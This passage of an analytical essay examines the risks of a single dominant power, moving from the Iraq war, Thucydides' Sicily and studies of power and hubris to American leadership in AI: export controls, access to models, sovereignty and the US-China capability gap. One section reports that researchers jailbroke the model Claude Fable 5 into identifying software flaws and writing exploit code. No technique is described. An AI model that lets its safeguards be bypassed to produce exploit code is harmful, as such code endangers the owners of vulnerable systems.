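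The September attacks strengthened their position. The next day, Bush pressed his counterterrorism staff to look for a connection to Saddam. Secretary of State Colin Powell objected that attacking Iraq without evidence that it was involved would alienate America's allies. Bush sided with Powell for the moment, but he did not have to answer the objection, and he told another adviser that Iraq's turn would come after Afghanistan.

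Foreign opposition did not stop the war either. France, Germany and Russia objected, and the Security Council did not authorise it. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory, which forced the army to change its plan, but the invasion went ahead in March 2003. The Bush administration also claimed a right to preventive war that it denied to other states. Jervis thought this double standard made sense for a hegemon, which acts early so that other states do not have to.

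Wolfowitz argued in 2001 that Saddam's regime was brittle and might break in a few weeks. He was right about that, and Baghdad fell about three weeks into the 2003 invasion. The disastrous assumptions were about what would happen next. In February 2003 the army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers. Wolfowitz replied that he found it hard to imagine needing more troops to keep the peace than to win the war.

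That reply made sense if Iraqis would quickly govern themselves. According to Jervis, the administration believed that democracy needed no demanding preconditions and would thrive once the old regime was gone. The administration based its estimate of how many soldiers to send on this moral belief about what people want. The invading force was too small to stop the looting of Baghdad, and in May the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men unemployed. In 2004, the American government's inspectors concluded that Iraq had held no stockpiles of banned weapons before the invasion.

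Estimates of deaths in the Iraq War differ because they count different things. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reports of individual incidents, has documented roughly 190,000 to 210,000 violent civilian deaths since 2003. A household survey that Amy Hagopian and colleagues published in 2013 estimated about 405,000 excess deaths in Iraq by mid-2011, including deaths from causes such as failing health care. Its uncertainty range was 48,000 to 751,000. About 4,500 American soldiers also died. Iraqis killed many of the civilians, but the invasion had removed the state that might have kept order. A full account would subtract the people Saddam would have killed if he had stayed in power, a number nobody can estimate well.

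Before the Iraq war, the White House budget director suggested it would cost $50–60 billion. In 2023 the Costs of War project at Brown University put the American cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria at $2.89 trillion, including veterans' care until 2050. The later figure covers much more, but the gap would remain large after any plausible adjustment.

The correction came slowly, and no rival great power forced it. American voters re-elected Bush in November 2004, a month after the inspectors reported. By the November 2006 elections, the insurgency had killed almost 3,000 American soldiers, and voters took control of Congress away from Bush's party. Bush announced Rumsfeld's resignation the next day. Even then, he sent more troops, and violence fell over the following year.

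The United States withdrew its troops from Iraq at the end of 2011, on a date it had agreed with Iraq's elected government in 2008. A later attempt to keep some troops there failed, largely because Iraqi politicians would not give them legal immunity. Defenders of American hegemony can fairly point out that the United States had helped create a government that could tell it to leave, and that it did leave. But the withdrawal came more than eight years after the invasion. Iraqis had suffered most of the harm and had no vote in the American elections that changed the policy.

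### Athens in Sicily

The usual ancient parallel is the Athenian invasion of Sicily, described by the historian Thucydides. In 415 BCE the Athenian assembly voted to send a fleet to the island, although most citizens had little idea how large or populous it was. Nicias, one of the commanders, opposed the plan and tried to frighten the voters by describing the huge force it would need, but they enthusiastically approved that force. Thucydides adds that some opponents kept quiet for fear of seeming unpatriotic. The expedition was wiped out two years later, many of Athens' subject allies revolted, and Athens lost its war with Sparta in 404.

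The silent opponents and the growing ambitions fit two of the mechanisms well, but the case fits the other two poorly. Athens had a powerful rival in Sparta, which sent a general who helped defeat the expedition. The Athenians were also not especially self-righteous. A year earlier, in Thucydides' account, their envoys had told the small island of Melos that justice applied only between equals. When Melos refused to submit, Athens killed its men and enslaved its women and children. A state can evidently overreach even when it has a powerful enemy and makes few claims to virtue.

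### Experiments on power and judgement

Historical cases can't isolate the effects of power, so psychologists have tried to do so in the laboratory. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall having power over someone, and others to recall being under someone's power. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About 33 percent of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the second. This suggested that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view.

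Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, where 1 would mean no difference. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the study in person and online and found an odds ratio of 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). A small effect is still possible, but one as large as the original looks unlikely. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that the multi-laboratory project Many Labs 3 also failed to find an effect on perspective-taking.

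Lammers et al., who include Galinsky, answer that recalling power changes behaviour only if the memory comes easily, and how easily it comes may vary between groups of people. That might explain the failures, but it also makes the finding harder to apply to presidents.

Other results have been similarly fragile. SPSP, a professional society for social psychologists, describes a 2015 attempt to repeat earlier work on "power poses". People who stood in expansive postures said they felt more powerful but did not take more risks. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that temporarily feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others.

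Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, combined 132 samples and found that, on average, people with more power, meaning control over resources, behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved more ethically. This would favour a hegemon that depends on others' respect over one that can command them. However, much of the evidence is correlational, and ruthless people may be more likely to gain power in the first place.

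SPSP reports a 2024 study by Lamprinakos and colleagues in which feeling powerful made people trust whatever they were already thinking. It led people to cheat more if they had been thinking favourably about cheating, and less if they had been thinking badly of it. If this holds for governments, power might make a hegemon with good values more faithful to them. It would also make false factual beliefs, such as a wrong estimate of how many soldiers an occupation needs, harder for the hegemon to doubt, because it would be more confident in all its factual beliefs.

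None of these studies tested heads of government, and spending a few minutes recalling a time when one had power is a poor substitute for years in office. The studies therefore give only weak support to the idea that power corrupts judgement.

### The hubris syndrome

In 2009 David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that long success in office can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. After studying a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, they thought that George W. Bush and Tony Blair, his main ally in Iraq, had both developed it.

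Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, summarises their test for hubris syndrome. A leader must show at least three of fourteen symptoms, including at least one of five that are not part of other disorders. Those five include identifying oneself with the nation, using the royal "we", and one close to what Niebuhr feared, being so sure a policy is morally right that its cost and practicality hardly seem to matter.

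The syndrome is not in the standard diagnostic manuals. Selten supports adding it, but concedes that affected leaders are very unlikely to cooperate with an examination, so it is hard to test whether independent experts would agree on who has it. He suggests following successful young politicians over time, or watching leaders in office for more than eight or ten years. Researchers have also found that leaders judged to be hubristic speak differently, for example by using "we" more often relative to "I". But this evidence depends on those leaders having been judged correctly in the first place.

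Biographies make that judgement difficult because their writers know how the story ended. Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who took an enormous gamble by sending a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982. People remember her as bold because she won, but they would probably call the same decision reckless if she had lost. Freedman also prefers simpler explanations than illness. President Kennedy approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961 after accepting poor advice, and handled the missile crisis much better the next year because he had learned to question his advisers.

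If long tenure causes the syndrome, the syndrome is also a doubtful explanation for a war Bush started just over two years into his presidency. And the leaders of small countries can become hubristic too, so the diagnosis could at most explain why a particular hegemon erred. According to The Psychologist, Owen and Davidson's suggested remedies include term limits and holding leaders accountable. These are sensible whether or not the syndrome exists. Freedman notes that Thatcher's own cabinet removed her when her judgement seemed to be failing, but foreign governments have no comparable power over an American president.

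### What defenders of hegemony can answer

States that face equals also make terrible mistakes. Europe's great powers were fairly evenly matched in 1914, and they still started a war that killed millions. Saddam Hussein invaded two neighbours, although Iraq was never close to being a hegemon. The United States fought in Vietnam while the Soviet Union armed the other side. Truthdig's *Robert Kagan and the Ruin of Ideas* uses Vietnam and Iraq as evidence against benevolent hegemony, but Vietnam is at least as clear evidence that having a rival doesn't prevent disaster.

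Defenders can add that Iraq was one decision among many. Jervis describes American policy from the end of the Cold War until 2001 as essentially conservative, with frequent but small interventions meant to preserve the existing order. The United States was just as dominant in those years, so Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, ask how far policy after 2001 reflected the peculiarities of the Bush administration and how far the distribution of power. Jervis thinks both mattered, and he gives weight to Bush's religious convictions and his attraction to certainty and grand gestures.

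This is a good reply to the claim that unchecked power always leads to overreach. It is less comforting to a country that depends on the hegemon's restraint, because a decade of caution did not protect Iraq once the president and the public mood had changed.

People can also die when powerful states choose not to intervene, and Rwanda is the standard example. In 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi, in about a hundred days. The United States did not intervene, and it supported a deep cut in the small United Nations force already there. The force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, believed that 5,000 well-equipped troops could have prevented much of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman was more pessimistic, estimating in 2000 that even a large American intervention, begun once the genocide was clearly under way, would have saved about 125,000 people.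 Even by his estimate, a rule against foreign intervention would have ruled out saving a great many lives.

Rwanda is a strong argument for having states able and willing to act, but less so for leaving one of them unchecked. The United States was free to intervene and chose not to, which is the capriciousness Waltz described. Several middle-sized countries could have supplied 5,000 soldiers between them, though they might have needed American aircraft to get there in time.

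### What a fair comparison would need

A list of a hegemon's disasters can't show that it errs at a higher rate than other states, because a hegemon also makes more decisions. Suppose a hegemon intervenes 40 times and 4 interventions go badly wrong, while a state with strong rivals intervenes 10 times and 1 goes badly wrong. Both err 10 percent of the time, but the hegemon causes four times as many disasters, so other countries have more reason to fear it even though its judgement is no worse.

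Monteiro notes that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter of its time at war. This is some evidence for Jervis's idea that missions grow with capacity, but it doesn't show that the wars were mistakes, and one country's experience can't establish a general law. Jervis later wrote in *Unipolarity* (2012) that there was neither a powerful theory of unipolarity nor much evidence about it.

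A better study would start with decisions, including decisions to stay out, and judge each one by what the government could have known at the time. Otherwise it would repeat the problem Freedman found with Thatcher. The study would also record how long each error lasted. Vietnam and Iraq, the obvious cases to compare, offer little support for relying on rivals to shorten errors. American ground troops fought for about eight years in Vietnam, where the enemy had Soviet and Chinese support, and stayed for a little under nine in Iraq, when the United States had no rival superpower.

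A war in 2026 complicates the comparison further. Kagan, who had supported the invasion of Iraq, criticised the war with Iran that year. But Walt already counted China as an American peer by then, so the United States was arguably no longer a unipolar power, and China's strength did not keep Iran safe.

A country's safety may therefore depend less on how many great powers exist than on whether one of them will defend it. Researchers could test this by comparing how the same American governments behaved in different regions. Waltz saw little sign of American self-restraint over the previous century in Central America, where no other power could stop the United States. The United States was much more careful in Europe during the Cold War, and did not send troops to help Hungary in 1956. The comparison holds the president, the constitution and the professed ideals constant, though Europe was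 also richer and more important to Washington. If the difference remained after allowing for that, it would be good evidence that the caution came more from Soviet power than from American benevolence.

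## What the leading AI state shares and what it keeps

Most governments will deal with a leading AI state as customers, not enemies, so whether its lead is good for them depends on which of its products they can use and on what terms. Kindleberger's theory was about public goods, but a leading state can withhold much of what it supplies in AI.

### Which AI products are public goods

| | Can the supplier shut people out? | Does one person's use leave less for others? |
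|---|---|---|
| Published safety research and software repairs | No | No |
| Published model weights | No | No |
| Access to a hosted frontier model | Yes | Only when the data centres are full |
| Chips | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading | No | No |

A developer in Nairobi can use published safety research, a repair to widely used software, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, without leaving less for anyone else. But a downloaded model is useless without chips, and a chip installed in one country can't also be installed in another. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent.

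When a government withholds a dangerous tool, everyone benefits, but most of the burden falls on the people who are refused it. If a government keeps a tool for cyberattacks away from criminals, hospitals everywhere are safer, including in countries that did nothing to help. But it can do this only by refusing the tool to particular people, some of whom wanted it for defence. The evidence of danger is often secret, so those people can't easily tell whether the government is protecting them or keeping an advantage for itself.

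Project Glasswing gave cyber defenders chosen by Anthropic early access to Mythos Preview. That access was a club good, but the defenders used it to produce software repairs that nearly everyone could share. Giving the model to everyone would have given it to attackers too, so there was a strong case for keeping the club small.

Its members still had an advantage because they could examine their own systems first. A foreign tax office that runs software from a local contractor gains little until someone with access to the model examines that software. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which leaves organisations that are slow to update more exposed for a while.

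### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

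On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it, effective immediately, from giving any foreign national access to either of its new frontier models without a licence. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the rule also covered citizens of allied countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

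*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them.

Anthropic's later tests supported its account. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the tests covered only what was in Amazon's report. Even so, if a freely available Chinese model could do the same work, withdrawing Fable did little to protect the world from that danger.

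Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which using software remotely did not count as exporting it. One of the rules Commerce relied on concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

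On 26 June, Commerce let chosen American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to give its other partners, including those abroad, access to Mythos 5.

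The immediate harm to foreign users was probably small. Fable had been available to them for only three days, and they could go back to the model they were using the week before. American customers lost access too, which gave foreigners some accidental protection. The government could not cut them off without also angering Americans and hurting an American company. If companies learn to verify nationality quickly, the next order could spare American users and last much longer.

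The episode showed foreign governments how little say they had. They got no notice of the order and had no right to appeal it, and it applied to allies too. Anthropic and Washington negotiated the return of access to Fable. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models, a large allocation of compute for testing and research, and its reports on cyber threats before publication. Commerce ended the licence requirement without giving up the authority it had claimed.

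### What Washington offers its partners

The American AI Exports Program is the US government's main effort to spread American AI abroad. Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. They had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department now calls the program American SI Exports, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

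The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the programme's terms. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should normally own at least 51 percent of the entity that owns the model. A consortium may build on a foreign open-weight model if an American company adapts and supports it, but not on a Chinese one. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its own country.

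A buyer without the skills to assemble all this could benefit greatly from a working package. But the support listed in the notice, such as diplomatic introductions and faster review of export licences, goes to the sellers. Commerce doesn't guarantee sellers that it will approve a licence, and buyers get no promise that the technology will keep working. This is ordinary export promotion, which can benefit both sides without being a public good.

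Pax Silica deals with the supply chain behind these products. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain were the first countries to join the United States in it. India joined in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). Members can benefit from supplies of chips and minerals that no single rival can interrupt. The arrangement also reduces the United States' dependence on Chinese minerals.

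The European Union joined in June, in the middle of the Fable dispute. According to Reiners's *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), France dropped its objections after getting informal assurances that Europe would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. The main request of Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, was guaranteed access to American chips and models. The EU signed without this guarantee, even though it had things the United States needed, including the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticizes the EU for joining without a debate in the European Parliament.

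### How a leader could draw rent, and what limits it

An American company could charge foreigners well above cost if they had no alternative. Suppose its model is worth $100 a month to a foreign firm and costs $30 to supply. The firm would pay up to $100, which leaves the supplier a rent of $70. Now suppose the firm could instead download an open-weight model that is worth $80 to it and costs $20 to run. The open-weight model would leave the firm $60 better off, so it would pay no more than $40 for the American one, and the rent would fall to $10.

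If a second American company sells an equally good model, competition should push the price towards $30. But the American government can order both companies to stop selling abroad. A foreign firm that was paying $30 would then lose $70 a month if it had no substitute, but only $10 if it could use the open model. Competition among American companies therefore protects foreigners from high prices but not from being cut off by the American government, while foreign or downloadable models protect them from both.

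Switching is rarely free. If the firm has built its systems around the American model and changing them would cost the equivalent of $25 a month, being cut off costs it $35 a month. The supplier could also raise its price to $65 before the firm would leave. So a cheap package that is hard to leave can be worse for the buyer over time than a more expensive one that works with other companies' products.

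A leader can also take rent in forms other than money. It can require customers to avoid certain rival suppliers, threaten to withdraw access to win an unrelated trade dispute, or gain access to customers' data. Rohozinski notes that the CLOUD Act gives the American government legal reach into data held by American firms, wherever they store it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That is a sensible safety measure, but it means a foreign customer has to trust both the company and American law.

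Chinese open-weight models are already a serious alternative. Lawfare reports that their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. This shows that many developers find these models good enough to use. It doesn't show that American companies have lost most of their business, because the figure measures text processed rather than money spent, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may be unusually sensitive to price.

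People can also adapt these models to needs that a distant supplier might never get round to. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal adapted Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 20 African languages. They didn't need to ask Alibaba for continued access, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. But the developer can still keep its next model private, so if a country relies on Chinese generosity, its AI may slowly fall behind.

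No government can recall a model once its weights are published, which makes it harder for the leading state to profit from controlling access or to restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous. A defender of American leadership could reasonably say that some capabilities should stay within a closed group, even if the United States profits from controlling access to it. This argument is strongest for capabilities that only the leader has. It was weak in June, when the disputed capability was already available for download. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that this availability made the ban hard to sustain.

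The American government has accepted similar reasoning about chips. In 2025 it relaxed controls on sales of some Nvidia chips to China, arguing that tighter controls would let Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, take the market. China, the main rival of the United States, thus got better terms partly because it had an alternative to Nvidia.

### Who captures the economic gains

A country can lead in building AI without leading in using it. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.3 percent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which had both invested in fast internet and digital training, were among the heaviest users, while the United States ranked 24th. A country can therefore gain a good deal from models that others paid to develop.

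The number of users is a crude measure because it counts a person drafting an email the same as a company redesigning a factory. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7 percent said they used AI significantly, and 27 percent didn't use it at all. These figures are a year old and may be out of date, since AI changes quickly. Rich countries had also adopted AI faster than poor ones, so the countries with the most to gain from cheap expertise may be getting the least of it.

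Private investment in American AI companies was about $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, though this comparison leaves out the Chinese government's heavy spending. If these investments succeed, much of the return will go to the American companies' shareholders, some of whom are foreign. Suppliers of essential parts, such as Taiwanese chipmakers, also earn a share.

Users in any country will probably keep most of the benefit if models stay cheap and close substitutes remain available, but more of it will go to the supplier if one pulls far ahead. Current adoption figures can't show which will happen, because they come from a period of fierce competition. It would be more useful to track what foreign customers pay for models of a given quality and how quickly they can replace a model they lose access to.

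### The view from dependent states

Columnist Ross Douthat wrote during the June dispute that if economies come to run on AI made and regulated in America, Washington will control the "on-off switch" (The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026)). Supporters of AI sovereignty conclude that a state needs to control some models and compute itself. Rohozinski adds that a foreign government that uses an American model to judge its exposure to American sanctions has given up some control of its own statecraft. A company that used a Chinese model to study its dependence on China would have a similar problem.

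Reiners thinks the fear of a kill switch is overblown. He argues that the June order was a hasty response to a security scare, and that a White House that wanted to coerce Europe could find ways that didn't damage America's most profitable companies. This is a good reason to doubt that Washington will often cut off allies to bully them. It is less reassuring about accidents and panics. European users lost Fable although nobody was trying to coerce them, and a hospital that depends on a model needs it to keep working, whatever the reason for a shutoff.

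Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has dismissed Europe's ambitions as backward and counterproductive. Building a complete national alternative would be very expensive, and most countries that tried would end up with a worse model. Canada has roughly a tenth of the world's top AI researchers, by Rohozinski's account, but attracts under 2 percent of AI venture capital. Its 2024 budget set aside $2 billion for sovereign compute over five years, while a single American project, Stargate, has commitments of $500 billion over four.

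Sovereignty makes more sense as insurance. A country can rent the best American model for most purposes and keep a weaker one running for hospitals, power grids and government offices. Switzerland released its own open model, Apertus, in September 2025. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France asked for partnership with the United States but said he would also increase funding for French AI in case cooperation broke down (WOKV). The premium is the cost of maintaining the weaker model. In the example above, it would be worth paying if the backup reduced a $70 loss to $10 and cutoffs were frequent or long enough.

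### What a guarantee would have to contain

A guarantee of access has to bind the American government through a treaty or a law, because a contract with an AI company can be overridden. Even if Anthropic had promised a French hospital uninterrupted access to Fable, the Commerce Department's order would have overridden the promise. In June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) described as open to countries or companies. But Reiners reports that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

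A useful guarantee would let the government withdraw a model only for stated reasons, and would require the same evidence to cut off foreigners as Americans. It would need an exception for emergencies, since the government shouldn't have to wait 90 days to stop a model that is helping people build weapons. The government would have called what happened in June an emergency, so the terms of the exception matter more than the general rule. An emergency withdrawal could expire after, say, three days unless an independent panel had seen the evidence and agreed. Foreign customers would need the right to bring their case to the panel, and compensation if the government was wrong.

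Publishing the rules would help as well, because foreign buyers can't plan around rules they aren't allowed to read. In August the administration reportedly finalised a framework for releasing frontier models but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Any government might break such a promise under enough pressure, so buyers should also make it easier to switch suppliers. They can insist on keeping their data in a form other models can use, refuse clauses that ban rival suppliers, and ask for continued access to the previous model whenever the newest one goes offline. They could test their dependence by switching off the American model for a day and seeing what stops working. If hospitals have to close, the buyers depend on the model rather than just finding it useful, however generous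 the price.

Governments may soon have a chance to ask for such terms. Commerce was due to open a second route into its export programme on 30 November, for groups of companies formed around particular foreign deals. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that these groups need to supply only the parts a deal requires. A country could therefore buy American chips through the programme and try to negotiate the right to run its own model on them.

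## Could a lead in AI become permanent dominance?

Countries can bargain over access to American AI only while other suppliers are close enough behind to be a real alternative. Several Chinese companies are close enough now, but they may not stay close if a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead. If they fell too far behind, other countries would lose their alternative to American AI and much of their power to correct American conduct.

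### The American lead in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. American companies have made every one of the index's top-ranked models since 2023. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

American officials have reached similar estimates. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December and matched an Anthropic model from February at cyber tasks. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more, well short of the 12 to 24 months it hopes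 for.

Other measures suggest that the gap has nearly closed. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of web-design coding tests. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford had published a lower figure in April.

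The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. The gap was small because neither had much room to do better. On a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, which performed significantly below the newest frontier models. A government that fears an attack should care more about the cyber results than about the averages.

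Gaps in months are easier to interpret, but they are uncertain too. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. If a Chinese model released in June scores between American models from December and February, it is six or four months behind, depending on which of the two it is compared with. Tests of public models also miss models that companies have built but not released.

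The lead may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and linked this partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would still be within the range of the past three years. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *China closes the technology gap with the US*.

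The American lead in compute is much larger. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of compute and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will reach 15 percent by 2031. Five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

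These figures understate what Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves out smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, so even several times as many smuggled chips would not change the balance much.

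Chinese developers are roughly half a year behind American developers, with perhaps a fifth of the compute. Having more compute has not yet given the United States a long lead, whether Chinese developers keep up through their own ideas or by copying American models.

A lag of a few months could still become dangerous if progress sped up. If AI's capability doubles every year, a developer seven months behind faces a rival about 1.5 times as capable. If it doubles every month, that rival is 128 times as capable. A mild version of this effect may already exist. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were only four months behind closed ones, but 8 points lower on its index. Those 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress at the average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year.

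### How one economy could outgrow the rest

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough to allow complete world domination. People usually imagine a state gaining one through new weapons. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could instead gain one just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anybody.

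A lead in AI could not become permanent dominance at ordinary growth rates. If two economies both grow by 2 percent a year, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks that AGI could change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

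He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k is a constant. At any moment, the country's growth rate is k times its output. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader's starting output is 2, and the follower's is 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
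| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

Over 45 years, the leader's growth rate rises from 2 to 20 percent a year, while the follower's rises only from 1 to 1.8 percent. The follower ends up 82 percent richer, but its economy goes from half the size of the leader's to an eleventh. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation can apply only until growth meets some physical limit.

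The example treats each country as if it grew alone. If countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output, so the other countries could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output, alone or with partners. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson thinks AGI might also take the United States past half without its allies, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise relative to everyone else would take the American share from 25 percent to about 70 percent. This is a loose guide, since Britain started with a much smaller share, which is easier to multiply.

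Even a country with most of the world's output depends on others for essential goods. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and at such high growth rates it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

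This reply depends on everyone losing equally. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost a third of theirs, its share would drop to 43 percent and the others would outgrow it. A country that relies on imported chips for its AI could well lose more than its partners.

A third objection, which Davidson finds the most convincing, is that other countries would copy the leader. Copying helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even a graph showing how performance improved with more computing helped others build similar systems. Rivals can also learn from what a company sells, by training their own models on its models' outputs or by taking apart its robots.

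He also expects companies to spread the technology through ordinary business. AI can provide advice and designs, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, for example, German manufacturers, whose workers would then build the new robots in Germany. Those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made Americans richer, and many Americans would object to keeping friendly democracies poor.

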